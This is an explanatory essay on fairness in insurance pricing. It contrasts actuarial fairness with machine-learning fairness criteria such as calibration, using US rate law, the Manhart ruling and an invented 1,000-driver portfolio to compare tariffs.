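# Actuarial fairness and machine learning fairness in insurance pricing

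## How an insurance price is set and what is in dispute

Insurers set each policyholder's premium before they know what that policyholder's claims will cost. Actuaries have long judged premiums by the principle of actuarial fairness, which holds that each policyholder's premium, before expenses and profit, should equal the expected cost of the risk they bring. Expected cost is the average claims cost that the insurer predicts for people with given characteristics. Over the past decade, machine learning researchers have written dozens of definitions of fairness, mostly for yes-or-no decisions such as hiring and lending, as Huang and Xin note in *Designing Fairness in Insurance Pricing*. Insurance prices can meet the actuaries' principle and fail several of these definitions, and the definitions also conflict with one another.

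### From claims to a premium

An insurer sells a promise whose cost arrives later, so it has to estimate that cost in advance. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for trainee actuaries, build the estimate around one identity:

premium = losses + claim-handling costs + underwriting expenses + underwriting profit

Losses are the payments to claimants. Claim-handling costs include outside lawyers' fees, and underwriting expenses cover agents' commissions, advertising, office costs and premium taxes. The profit pays for the capital that the insurer must hold in case claims exceed premiums. In setting a price, insurers use past claims only as evidence about future ones, after adjusting for inflation, changes in the law and similar factors. An insurer that had a bad year is not supposed to recover the money through next year's rates.

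In the textbook's worked example, an insurer covers 2 million exposures (an exposure is a unit of risk, such as one house for one year) and receives 100,000 claims that cost $300 million. The claim rate is therefore 5%, and the average claim costs $3,000. Multiplying the two gives an average claims cost of $150 per exposure. If policyholders paid $400 million, the average premium was $200 per exposure and the loss ratio, meaning claims paid divided by premiums collected, was 75%.

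To get from expected cost to a price, the actuary divides by the share of the premium that remains for claims:

average premium = (L + F) / (1 − V − Q)

Here L is the expected cost of claims and claim handling per exposure, F is the fixed expense per exposure, V is the share of premium that goes to variable expenses such as commissions, and Q is the target profit share. In another example, Werner and Modlin set V at 30% and Q at 5%, which leaves 65% for claims. With those shares, the $150 above, and no claim handling or fixed expenses, the premium should be $150 / 0.65, or about $231. An insurer charging $200 is about 13% short. Insurers also watch the loss ratio of each customer segment. If one segment's ratio is well below the rest, its members are paying more per dollar of claims, so the loss ratio is a natural first check on whether prices follow cost.

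The price a customer sees may still differ from this calculation. In their survey *Fairness*, Fahrenwaldt, Furrer and colleagues (2024) point out that insurers may also model demand and optimize prices, and that actuarial research on fairness has mostly covered only the cost model.

### Rating factors and classes

A manufacturer with many plants may have enough claims history for an insurer to price it on its own record, but a household does not. Insurers therefore sort customers into classes using characteristics such as age or address, called rating factors. People with the same value on every factor are in the same class and pay the same rate.

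Insurers commonly set a base rate and multiply it by one number, called a relativity, for each factor. Werner and Modlin give a home insurance example with two factors, insured value and territory. A medium-value home in Territory 2 pays the base rate. The relativity is 1.43 for high-value homes and 0.73 for low-value homes, and it is 0.63 for Territory 1 and 1.24 for Territory 3. A high-value home in Territory 1 and a low-value home in Territory 3 therefore both pay about 90% of the base rate.

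Estimating the relativities is harder than applying them. Werner and Modlin built their example so that the true values are known, then estimated the territory effect by the older method of comparing average claims per home in each territory. This gave Territory 1 a relativity of 0.75, when the true value is 0.63, because 179 of its 294 homes are high-value and their higher claims raised the territory's average. Actuaries now avoid this error by fitting all the factors at once, typically in a generalized linear model, which estimates each factor's effect with the others held equal. But a model can only hold equal the factors it contains. If the law removes a factor that predicts claims, the remaining factors that correlate with it will absorb part of its effect, as the Territory 1 estimate absorbed part of the effect of home value.

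Insurers consider more than predictive power when they choose rating factors. A surgeon's skill surely affects malpractice claims, but insurers cannot measure it objectively, so they use board certification and years of experience instead. Annual mileage predicts car claims, but some insurers left it out because drivers estimate it badly and the insurer could not check. Werner and Modlin add social criteria, preferring factors that cause losses and that customers can influence. They report a consumer backlash against credit scores, which predict losses well for no obvious reason. The profession's own guidance is less strict about causation. The draft revision of the US standard, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, asks for a "rational explanation" of the link between a characteristic and the risk, but does not ask the actuary to demonstrate causation.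 The Board took comments until May 2024 and was still developing the revision in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

Competition pushes insurers to sort customers into finer risk classes. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022) explains that an insurer without rivals could charge everyone an average price. Once a rival offers low-risk customers a lower price, those customers leave, and the insurer that still charges the average keeps the ones who cost more to insure.

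### What machine learning changes

Barry and Charpentier describe the effect of finer classes with a standard decomposition of variance. Let Y be a policyholder's claims cost and let Θ stand for everything about that policyholder that bears on the risk. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Θ)] + Var(E[Y | Θ])

The first term is the variation due to luck among people with identical risk, which the insurer bears. The second term is the spread in expected cost between different kinds of policyholder, which premiums that follow Θ pass on to the policyholders. Because nobody observes Θ, insurers approximate it with classes, and each informative new factor moves some of the variance from the insurer to the policyholders.

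Machine learning can take this further through both data and algorithms. Devices in cars now record mileage by time of day and sudden changes in speed, so an insurer no longer has to rely on what the driver reports. An actuary who fits a linear model chooses which factors and combinations of factors to include. A method such as XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, searches for combinations by itself and may find some that nobody had thought of and that are hard to describe. Huang and Xin warn that these can include subtle correlations that reintroduce a protected attribute, a trait such as race or sex on which the law restricts different treatment.

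The headline figures on insurers' use of machine learning do not show how widely they use it in pricing. The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, told New York legislators that 92% of health insurers, 88% of auto insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers in its surveys were using AI or machine learning, planning to, or exploring it (*Testimony of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners*, 2025). These figures include insurers that had not yet adopted the tools. Hilton's *NAIC survey* reports that, of the 193 auto insurers, most of those using the tools applied them to claims, and only a minority to underwriting or rating. The health figure also includes generalized linear models, which the auto and home surveys left out, according to the NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025). The auto survey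 dates from 2022, and use in pricing has probably grown since.

Frees and Huang (2023), in *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary*, think that big data has not changed the fundamental issues, and that credit-based scoring raised the same ones earlier. They think privacy and algorithmic proxies now matter more than before.

### The US rate standard

In the United States the states regulate insurance prices, and most require, in the same words, that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Rate standards*, a rate is excessive if it is likely to produce an unreasonably high profit, and inadequate if it clearly cannot cover projected losses and expenses. Two rates within a class may differ without being unfairly discriminatory if each "reflects equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". The North Carolina General Assembly's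 *Rate standards* contain the same words.

The statutes forbid only rates that discriminate "unfairly", meaning price differences that cost does not explain. A ban on all discrimination would end pricing by risk, because sorting customers by risk is discrimination in the neutral sense of telling them apart. The law counts it as fair for a driver with twice the expected claims to pay roughly twice as much for them. Regulators have long read the phrase in roughly this way. Barry and Charpentier trace it to the Kansas insurance regulator, who in 1909 called a rate "not unfairly discriminatory" if it treated similar people in the same way.

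Actuaries tie the phrase directly to expected cost. Under the fourth principle in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988), a rate passes all three tests if it is a sound estimate of the expected future costs of an individual risk transfer. The Society rescinded the statement in December 2020, then reinstated it in May 2021 as a reference for US-regulated ratemaking.

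This standard compares individual policyholders rather than groups. One racial group could pay far more than another on average, and the rates would still pass as long as each price tracked cost. Prices don't have to track cost perfectly, since both states let insurers average broadly across the members of a group policy. Separate rules prohibit particular rating factors, such as gender, which some states ban and others allow.

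### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means setting a different price because of the protected attribute itself. The European Union bans it for sex, and a 2011 court ruling known as Test-Achats made unisex insurance rates mandatory. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) puts the rule as an equation, with π for the premium and x for everything else in the customer's risk profile:

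π(x, man) = π(x, woman) = π(x) for every x

An insurer can charge the same price to two people who differ only in sex and still use factors that correlate with sex, although the law rules out some proxies.

Indirect discrimination arises when the insurer doesn't use a protected attribute, but a neutral-looking factor disadvantages one group. Huang and Xin imagine two drivers of the same age, with comparable cars and long safe records, who live across the street from each other. One pays hundreds of dollars more because a ZIP code boundary runs down the street. Where ZIP codes correlate with race, prices will partly correlate with it too. Most jurisdictions prohibit direct discrimination, but Huang and Xin describe indirect discrimination as a legal grey zone. Some legislatures have begun to address it, including Colorado's, which passed a statute on testing in 2021.

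The label "indirect" covers two different situations. A group may pay more because its members more often live where claims cost more for everybody. It may also pay more because an address helps the insurer infer that a customer belongs to the group. The second situation is proxy discrimination, in which a permitted factor affects the price because it helps to infer a protected attribute.

People also disagree about whether discrimination has to be intentional. After states forbade racial factors, US insurers and lenders deliberately marked out areas by the race of their residents, a practice called redlining. A pricing model can produce a similar pattern without anyone intending it, and Fahrenwaldt and colleagues stress that discriminatory effects need no intent. The National Council of Insurance Legislators, a body of US state lawmakers, takes a narrower view. Its model bill for states,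 the *Property/Casualty Insurance Modernization Act* (2026), treats a rate based on proxy discrimination as unfair even if an actuary can justify it by cost, but counts only the intentional substitution of a neutral factor for a prohibited one as proxy discrimination.

### The dispute, and a portfolio to test it on

The dispute is much older than machine learning. In 1884 Massachusetts barred life insurers from charging Black and white customers different rates. In 1896 Frederick Hoffman, with the support of the insurer Prudential, published a book of mortality figures to argue that equal rates were inequitable. The question was much the same as it is now, namely how much of a difference in expected cost between protected groups may be reflected in premiums. The actuarial position is that each person should pay the expected cost of their own risk. On the calibration position, the same premium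 should mean the same expected cost in every group. The proxy position is that permitted factors may not stand in for a protected trait, and the parity position is that groups should pay the same, either outright or among people with similar risks. An insurer cannot in general satisfy everyone, because several of the standard criteria are incompatible unless the groups have equal base rates, as Huang and Hooker note in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich describe the same tension from the insurer's side in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026). Merging classes so that each has a similar mix of groups can mean pooling people with different risks, which moves their premiums away from their individual cost.

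An example portfolio of 1,000 drivers makes the disagreement easier to follow. The numbers are invented, so the gap between the groups is not evidence about any real population.

| | City drivers | Expected yearly cost, city | Country drivers | Expected yearly cost, country | Total cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 600 | 100 | 400 | 280,000 | 560 |
| Group B | 100 | 500 | 400 | 300 | 170,000 | 340 |
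| Everyone | 500 | | 500 | | 450,000 | 450 |

Before expenses and profit, the insurer has to collect 450,000 in premiums, for an expected loss ratio of 100%. If it lowers one driver's premium, it must raise another's by the same amount.

City driving costs 200 more than country driving in either group, and a driver from group A costs 100 more than one from group B in either place. On average, A drivers cost 220 more than B drivers. Of that gap, 100 is the difference between A and B drivers in the same place. The other 120 arises because 80% of A drivers live in the city, compared with 20% of B drivers. That is a difference of 60 percentage points, and 60% of 200 is 120. An insurer that knows only the address cannot separate the two parts. Most of its city drivers belong to A, so the average city claim includes some of the difference between the groups, much as Territory 1's average included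 the cost of its expensive homes.

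## The actuarial position: each person pays the expected cost of their own risk

Actuarial fairness takes every relevant characteristic into account, including a protected one. Let Y be a year's claims cost, X the ordinary rating factors and D the protected attribute. Then the premium π, before expenses and profit, is

π(x, d) = E[Y | X = x, D = d]

The expected value on the right weights each possible claims total by its probability. Heras, Pradier and Teira, in *What was fair in actuarial fairness?*, give the example of a policy with an 18% chance of costing the insurer 50, a 1% chance of costing it 100, and an 81% chance of costing it nothing. The fair premium is 0.18 × 50 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.

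In the example portfolio, X is the address and D is the group, so there are four prices. City drivers pay 600 in group A and 500 in group B, while country drivers pay 400 in group A and 300 in group B. The expected loss ratio is 100% in each cell. To charge these prices, the insurer has to ask drivers which group they belong to and charge otherwise identical neighbors different amounts if their groups differ. That is direct discrimination, so an insurer can't apply the full rule where the law forbids such discrimination. The average A driver also pays 220 more than the average B driver. A strict defender of the rule sees nothing wrong with that, because A drivers cost 220 more on average.

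### From games of chance to advertising campaigns

Heras and colleagues trace the principle to Aristotle, who held that two people with equal claims on a good should each get the arithmetic mean of their shares. In the 16th century the Dominican theologian Domingo de Soto extended the idea to contracts that depend on chance. Soto wrote that partners who take unequal risks should divide the proceeds in proportion to those risks. This also helped to separate insurance from usury, because a lender who is repaid with interest whatever happens bears no risk, whereas an insurer bears risk and may charge for it.

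The Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens supplied the formula in 1657. Suppose a game pays b to the winner and a smaller sum a to the loser, with equal chances. To find a fair price for a seat, Huygens compared it with a second game, in which two players each stake x and the winner takes the 2x but gives a to the loser, keeping 2x − a. If 2x − a equals b, the two games offer the same prospects, so a seat in the first game is also worth x, which is (a + b)/2. We now call this the expected value. Huygens derived it from the idea of a fair contract, without measuring any probabilities.

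Insurance contracts are harder because nobody knows the chances. The French jurist Jean Domat thought a bargain over an uncertain event was fair if both sides were equally uncertain about it. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley used death records from the city of Breslau to estimate the odds against dying within a year, which he put at 100 to 1 for a man of 20 and 38 to 1 for a man of 50. His method did not settle the fair price, because the mortality tables that multiplied over the next century gave conflicting prices. Heras and colleagues find that early actuaries rarely trusted the tables when they sold policies.

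Fröhlich and Williamson (2023), in *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning*, credit the modern formulation of actuarial fairness to the economist Kenneth Arrow's *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). They also distinguish the technical sense of "actuarially fair", which means that the premium equals the expected cost, from the moral sense, which means that such a premium is just. Many people use the term in the technical sense without believing that such premiums are just.

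American insurers promoted the moral sense in the 1970s, when civil rights activists were attacking redlining and feminists were attacking prices that differed by sex. According to *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020), the industry ran advertisements and campaigns to persuade the public that risk classification was inherently fair. *Industry Warriors* (Bunker, 2014) finds that insurers succeeded in presenting underwriting as a purely economic matter that lawmakers should leave to companies and the market. By the early 1980s, insurers had defeated the activists' push for a federal law on unisex insurance. The campaign served the industry, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Actuaries made it more carefully when they wrote for one another.

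### The case in its holders' words

Walters (1981) argues in *Risk Classification Standards* that people buy insurance because their actual losses may differ greatly from their expected losses, while insurers charge different prices because expected losses differ from person to person. Insurance, Walters writes, "is not a tax to redistribute wealth". On this view, members of the pool should share the cost of bad luck but not the differences in their expected losses.

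Walters rejects critics' claim that insurance is always a subsidy because drivers who don't crash pay for those who do. Nobody can tell in advance who will crash, so drivers who don't crash still get the protection they paid for. A subsidy arises when the insurer could have identified lower-risk customers but charged them the same as higher-risk ones. In the portfolio, a flat price of 450 makes each country driver from group B pay 150 more than their expected cost, while each city driver from group A pays 150 less. In total, it moves 65,000 a year from country drivers to city drivers. Under the American Academy of Actuaries' *Risk Classification Statement of Principles*, price differences should follow cost "with no intended redistribution or subsidy among the classes", which rules out this transfer.

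The Academy also argues that prices can make people safer. A discount for sprinklers encourages owners to install them, and cheaper life insurance for non-smokers gives smokers a reason to quit. Walters is more doubtful. He points out that few drivers wore seat belts at the time, so a surcharge of a few dollars was unlikely to change how they drove. He puts more weight on what the public learns from prices. If prices show that drivers in dense areas have unusually high claims, a government might tighten licensing or improve public transport, whereas a flat price would hide the problem. He cites a Federal Trade Commission report which says that the present system identifies high-risk drivers but does not create them.

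### How a flat price unravels

Actuaries rely most on the argument from adverse selection, the tendency of low-risk customers to leave when the price doesn't reflect their risk. Suppose the insurer in the example charges everyone 450. It breaks even as long as all 1,000 drivers stay. All 500 country drivers switch when a rival that knows each driver's address and group offers them their expected cost plus 10, which is 410 for group A and 310 for group B.

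| | Price | Drivers left | Premiums | Expected claims | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays the flat price | 450 | 1,000 | 450,000 | 450,000 | 100% |
| Country drivers leave | 450 | 500 | 225,000 | 290,000 | 129% |
| Insurer raises its price | 580 | 500 | 290,000 | 290,000 | 100% |
| City drivers from group B leave | 580 | 400 | 232,000 | 240,000 | 103% |
| Insurer raises its price again | 600 | 400 | 240,000 | 240,000 | 100% |

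The remaining city drivers cost 580 on average, so the insurer has to charge 580. The rival can then offer the 100 city drivers from group B a price of 510, and they leave too. That leaves the insurer with 400 city drivers from group A, who cost 600 each, so it ends up charging them 600, the actuarial price.

The Academy cites the example of assessment societies, which offered life insurance to their members. In the early 1900s, some of these societies ignored known differences in mortality between age groups. Younger members left for cheaper competitors or went without insurance. The price rose for everyone else, more members left, and the societies were left with fewer, older members paying more and more.

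For this to happen, rivals must be free to use the information and customers must be free to leave. If the law barred every insurer from asking about the group, the rival could still use addresses to attract the country drivers. But it couldn't tell the two groups apart in the city, and the price of 580 would hold unless drivers from group B gave up insurance altogether. The Academy itself accepts broad classes, or even a single class, where people must buy the insurance and can't choose the insurer. So adverse selection gives a single company a strong reason not to charge a flat price, but it is a weaker objection to a rule that binds every company.

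Some philosophers defend expected-cost pricing without arguing that the market would otherwise collapse. In *Fairness and Risk*, Baumann and Loi (2023) describe private insurance as an exchange that benefits both sides. People who dislike risk would rather pay a small certain sum than face a large uncertain loss, and those with similar risks can cover one another through an insurer without anyone having to be generous. A subsidy from low-risk to high-risk people would go beyond this exchange, and Baumann and Loi assume that none is called for.

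### Whether anyone has a risk of their own

A person's expected cost depends on what the insurer records about them, so the principle that each person should pay for their own risk doesn't give one right price per person. Suppose that half of the 400 city drivers in group A drive a lot and cost 700 a year, and the other half drive little and cost 500, so the average is still 600. An insurer that doesn't record mileage charges a low-mileage driver 600 and considers that price fair. Once it records mileage, the fair price for the same person with the same habits drops to 500. If it then adds occupation, the price may go up again, and the formula doesn't determine which characteristics to include. The sociologist François Ewald, whom Fröhlich and Williamson quote, concluded that "there is no such thing as an individual risk", because risk only becomes calculable across a population.

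Baumann and Loi think each person's expected claims are well defined but impossible to measure, because a year of claims shows only one of the possible outcomes. If so, nobody can check whether a particular person's premium is actuarially fair. They propose checking fairness for groups instead, which is the calibration position.

Walters concedes that an individual's expected loss is "inherently unknowable, even by the insured himself", but he considers a class homogeneous enough if it contains no clearly identifiable subgroup with a different expected cost. He says it is "bordering on a philosophical game" to call a class unfair because it must contain some lower-risk people whom nobody can identify. He also cites Stanford Research Institute researchers, who studied risk classification in the 1970s and argued that banning a predictive factor because it misprices some unidentifiable people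 leaves prices further from expected cost overall.

That is a good answer to people who would ban a factor only because it is imperfect. More information brings prices closer to cost on average. But the resulting estimate is still not a person's own risk, because it depends on which characteristics the insurer chooses to record. Finer classes also contain fewer people, so their averages are less reliable, and the Academy concludes that there is "no one statistically correct risk classification system". Policyholders therefore pay the average cost of a class that someone else has defined. Bailey (1980), in a review also titled *Risk Classification Standards*, criticized Walters's reasoning from inside the profession. Walters set strict standards for rating classes but exempted the rest of the pricing structure, including the choice of whom to insure. Bailey thought it unreasonable to call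 the standards necessary for rating classes when the pricing structure as a whole did not meet them.

Heras, Pradier and Teira (2024), in *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness*, revive Domat's idea in a form that doesn't need a true figure for the risk. They argue that a fair price is whatever the two sides agree on when they are equally uncertain about the insured event. This fits a merchant and an underwriter discussing a voyage better than it fits a driver and an insurer with millions of claims records, because the insurer may know much more about the driver's chances than the driver does.

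### Past injustice and unchosen risks

A price that matches expected cost can still charge people for an injustice. In 1881 the life insurers Prudential and Metropolitan began to penalize Black policyholders, citing average mortality rates. Ochigame, drawing on the historian Dan Bouk, describes the opposition led by Julius Chappelle, a Black Massachusetts legislator born in South Carolina before the Civil War. Opponents of Chappelle's bill to ban the practice presented death statistics, while he and his allies pointed to the prospect of Black Americans achieving equality. The bill became law in 1884, and five more states followed with bans. Race-based underwriting continued elsewhere for decades. The legal scholar Mary Heen cites a lawsuit over MetLife's practices from 1901 to 1972. The company was settling the suit in 2002, after setting aside $250 million for litigation and related costs.

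Actuaries reply that insurers don't cause these differences and can't fix them. Walters quotes the Stanford researchers, who thought that rejecting a sound set of factors because men and women pay different amounts is "choosing to be selectively blind". They thought the same about rejecting territories that correlate with race. Walters says that if high-risk people can't afford insurance, the solution may lie outside insurance. He has a point, since lower premiums don't prevent crashes or early deaths. But somebody has to bear the cost in the meantime, and expected-cost pricing leaves it with the people who have already been wronged.

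Insurers had defended HIV testing of applicants as fair. In *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic* (1990), the philosopher Norman Daniels replied that they were confusing actuarial fairness with moral fairness. To get from one to the other, they had to assume that people are entitled to profit from being at low risk, which was the point in dispute. Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher, raised a harder case in *Is Actuarially Fair Insurance Pricing Actually Fair?* (1997), about insurers that turned away battered women because they expected higher claims from them. The insurers may well have been right about the claims, but the women would still have lost coverage because someone else was violent.

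Other critics would let insurers charge for risks that people choose but not for those they are born with. Barry and Charpentier see this reasoning in the European ruling on unisex rates, which calls sex a characteristic the insured person cannot influence. Actuaries reject this distinction as a general requirement. Walters observes that nobody chooses their age, yet life insurance could hardly do without it. The Academy warns that people can often manipulate the factors they control. Choice is also hard to define. Barry and Charpentier mention people who live in disaster-prone areas because they can't afford to live elsewhere.

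Insurers don't have to claim that high-risk people are responsible for their risk. Fröhlich and Williamson, citing the philosopher Xavier Landes, note that responsibility isn't central to actuarial fairness as neoclassical economics understands it. Adverse selection gives insurers a reason to charge high-risk customers more even if nobody blames them. This argument shows that a voluntary market may need such prices, but not that a person with an inherited illness deserves to pay more. The campaigns of the 1970s had made the stronger claim that the prices were fair.

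### Manhart: accurate averages and individual women

In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered whether an accurate difference between the averages for men and women could justify charging individuals by sex. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran a pension plan for about 10,000 men and 2,000 women. Men and women with the same age, salary and length of service got the same monthly pension. Because women live longer on average, the department expected to pay them for more months, so it deducted 14.84% more from their wages than from those of comparable men. One woman had paid $18,171.40, including interest, while a comparable man would have paid $12,843.53. Women employees sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" in pay because of sex.

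The Court ruled six to two that the higher contributions were illegal. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, accepted that women as a class live longer than men. But many women die earlier than the average man, and those women had taken home smaller paychecks for years and would get nothing in return. Title VII protects individuals, so "even a true generalization about the class" could not justify the higher contributions. Stevens asked whether the employer would have treated the person differently if not for her sex.

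The department argued that men would otherwise subsidize women. Stevens answered that group insurance includes many subsidies. Unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married workers, who live longer, and "nothing more than habit makes one 'subsidy' seem less fair than the other". The department also hadn't applied its own principle consistently. It charged men and women equally for its death benefit, which is worth less to women because they tend to die later. When the department claimed to charge for longevity, not sex, Stevens replied that its contribution schedule divided people perfectly by sex but poorly by how long they lived.

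Supporters of the department also warned of adverse selection, with men leaving for cheaper pensions. But a man could leave the plan only by leaving his job. The department had charged men and women equally since 1975, after California changed its law, and could not point to any man who had left for that reason.

Chief Justice Warren Burger's dissent, which Leagle reproduces, is probably the best statement of the actuarial side by a judge. Burger wrote that an employer may not turn a woman away from heavy labor because women are weaker on average, since she can prove that the average doesn't apply to her. But nobody can prove a mortality table wrong about them until long after the plan has collected the money. Where a plan can't be tailored to the individual, he saw no reason to forbid "reliable statistical facts". Justice Harry Blackmun, who voted with the majority on the outcome, shared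 the worry and called it unrealistic to force an individual analysis onto insurance.

Burger had found a real gap in the majority's reasoning, because equal contributions don't treat people as individuals either. They charge everyone the average for men and women together. The majority treated sex differently from age or salary because Congress had put it on a list with race and national origin. Stevens noted that a white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9, so an employer allowed to use any accurate average could have set pension contributions by race. He left the question of fairness between classes to the legislature. The Stanford researchers whom Walters quotes had similarly allowed that a society might decide by specific statute not to tolerate distinctions based on some characteristic, provided it accepts the economic cost.

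Actuaries were less united than Burger's dissent might suggest. The Society of Actuaries and the Academy had warned in an officially neutral brief that unisex annuities could cause severe adverse selection. Seven members of the Society then wrote to the Court that the brief was largely opinion and that the Society had filed it without following its own rules, as The Actuary reported in *The Manhart Case* (1978). In a panel discussion that the Society published as *Risk Classification Policy Issues* (1981), the actuary Jay Ripps admitted that the profession had not persuaded people its prices were fair to individuals.

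The overlap argument especially frustrated Ripps. If you pair men and women by age at death, 80 to 85% of the women have a male match, so critics said that insurers were penalizing most women for the long lives of a few. Ripps accepted the figure but thought it irrelevant. Nobody knows in advance which women will live longest, so as far as the insurer can tell, every woman of a given age has the same expected cost. This answers the critics on cost, but it doesn't address Stevens's earlier question of whether an employer may sort its workers by sex at all.

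The ruling was narrow. It bound employers, awarded no retroactive refunds, and still let employers set aside equal sums that each retiree could use to buy an annuity on the open market. An Arizona retirement plan offered state employees annuities from companies the state had selected, which paid women less per month than men (*Equality in Pension Plans*). The Court ruled against that arrangement too in 1983 (*The Court's Decision*, Education Week, 1983). Insurers selling directly to the public remained outside Title VII. By the 1970s federal law banned sex discrimination in employment, housing and credit, but *Gendered Market Devices* (2024) finds no federal statute on how insurers set rates in any line of business until 2010, when the Affordable Care Act barred them from charging men and women different prices for health insurance.

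## The calibration position: the same premium should mean the same expected cost in every group

Calibration is tested on groups, since nobody can test a price on one driver. An insurer can take everyone who pays about the same premium, split them by group and compare the groups' average claims. Under the calibration position, prices are fair between the groups if the averages match.

### The definition

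Machine learning researchers call this condition sufficiency. With Y for a year's claims cost, π for the premium and D for the protected attribute, it requires that

E[Y | π = p, D = A] = E[Y | π = p, D = B] for every premium p

Calibration means that once you know what someone pays, learning their group doesn't change the claims you expect from them. The strict form requires people who pay the same premium to have the same distribution of claims, Y, in every group. Baumann and Loi require only equal averages, so one group could have many small claims and the other a few large ones.

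The equation does not specify the common average. If everyone who pays 580 has expected claims of 400, the insurer earns a large margin, but it earns the same margin on both groups. A stronger version, called multicalibration, also requires both averages to equal p, so that each group's premiums cover its claims at every price. Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin recommend it in *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* because insurers also need premiums to match claims overall.

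Actuarial fairness is stricter than calibration. If every premium equals the person's expected cost, everyone who pays p has an expected cost of p, whatever their group. But prices can be calibrated without being actuarially fair, because errors can cancel out within a group. If the city drivers from group A have expected costs of either 500 or 700 depending on their mileage, a price of 600 can match their average cost even though it is wrong for every one of them. So clear evidence that expected costs differ between groups paying the same premium shows that prices aren't actuarially fair, but finding no difference doesn't show that they are. Baumann and Loi add that a small sample or highly variable claims can hide a real difference.

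### Equal cover for equal money

Baumann and Loi also defend sufficiency without relying on actuarial fairness. They compare customers with one another, rather than comparing what a customer pays with what the insurer expects to pay out. Suppose that men and women each pay $800 a year, and that the men's expected claims are twice the women's. Customers are buying the expectation that the insurer will pay their claims, so the men get twice as much for the same premium. Baumann and Loi liken this to a baker who gives men twice as much bread as women for the same money. Their premise is that an insurer discriminates indirectly against a group that commits the same resources as another group but gets less in return.

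This argument works without anyone knowing an individual's true risk or deciding how much profit is fair, but it assumes that expected claims are the right measure of what a customer gains. Baumann and Loi themselves explain the demand for insurance partly by people's dislike of risk, which expected claims leave out. A driver with no savings probably gains more from the same cover than a rich driver.

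Supporters of calibration reject another common criterion, separation, which requires that people with the same actual claims pay the same premium on average in every group. A city driver from group A with an expected cost of 600 and a country driver from group B with an expected cost of 300 might both finish the year without a claim. Separation would compare their premiums as if they had been equally risky, but insurers have to set premiums before they know who will claim.

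The argument applies only to private insurance in which nobody expects low-risk customers to subsidize high-risk ones. Loi and Christoph Heitz had already argued in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) that violating calibration is unfair in some settings but not in others.

### Five tariffs for the same portfolio

Each tariff below collects 450,000 from the 1,000 drivers. The last column gives the average gap between a driver's premium and the expected cost for that driver's address and group.

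| Tariff | City A (cost 600) | City B (cost 500) | Country A (cost 400) | Country B (cost 300) | Loss ratio, A | Loss ratio, B | Multicalibrated? | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat price | 450 | 450 | 450 | 450 | 124% | 76% | No | 130 |
| Unaware price | 580 | 580 | 320 | 320 | 106% | 91% | No | 32 |
| Stretched address price | 633 | 633 | 267 | 267 | 100% | 100% | No | 53 |
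| Group only | 560 | 340 | 560 | 340 | 100% | 100% | Yes | 64 |
| Address and group | 600 | 500 | 400 | 300 | 100% | 100% | Yes | 0 |

The unaware price, which the insurer fits without the group as an input, fails this standard. City drivers all pay 580, but those from group A cost 600 and those from group B cost 500. The B drivers therefore pay 1.16 per unit of expected claims, while the A drivers pay 0.97. By this standard, the group with lower costs has grounds to complain. Charging by address and group would raise the average A premium from 528 to 560 and lower the average B premium from 372 to 340, so the gap between the groups would grow from 156 to 220. Anyone who thought A drivers were already paying too much would think this change made the problem worse.

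To repair a tariff, Denuit and colleagues replace each premium with the average claims of the people who pay it and belong to the same group:

new premium = E[Y | π, D]

In the city, this repair changes the premium from 580 to 600 for A drivers and 500 for B drivers. But the insurer now charges neighbors different prices because of their group, which is direct discrimination. A tariff based on address alone cannot meet the criterion, since A drivers cost 100 more in both places. Denuit and colleagues prove that, in general, the repaired premium depends on the protected attribute unless the group gives no further information about average claims once the original premium is known. They therefore recommend the criterion for attributes that insurers may use, such as health or disability. Where the law bans sex as a factor, they suggest checking a permitted factor that correlates with sex.

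An insurer can sometimes avoid the problem by collecting better data. If the difference of 100 between the groups came entirely from mileage, an insurer that recorded mileage could charge for it directly. Knowing a customer's group would then add no information, and the prices would meet the calibration standard without anyone having to state their group.

### Loss ratios as a fairness test

In a multicalibrated tariff, each group's loss ratio is 100% before expenses. Equal loss ratios are easier to achieve than multicalibration, because an insurer can overcharge some members of a group and undercharge others. The stretched address price does this by charging city drivers 367 more than country drivers, although city driving adds only 200 to the cost. Both groups have a loss ratio of 100%, yet a city driver from group B pays 633 for expected claims of 500.

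The insurance industry has often used loss ratios to answer charges of redlining. In *Matching Rate to Risk*, a report for a trade association of mutual insurers, Klein (2021) takes the reasoning from the economist Gary Becker. If companies overcharged minority customers, they would earn more on them, so loss ratios would be lower where those customers live. Klein cites a 2016 study by Pennsylvania's insurance department, which found loss ratios of 66.9% in the 28 majority-Black ZIP codes and 67.8% in the 25 ZIP codes with the lowest household incomes, compared with 64.0% statewide. Klein's own analysis of national data found that loss ratios tended to fall as income rose, though some states showed the opposite.

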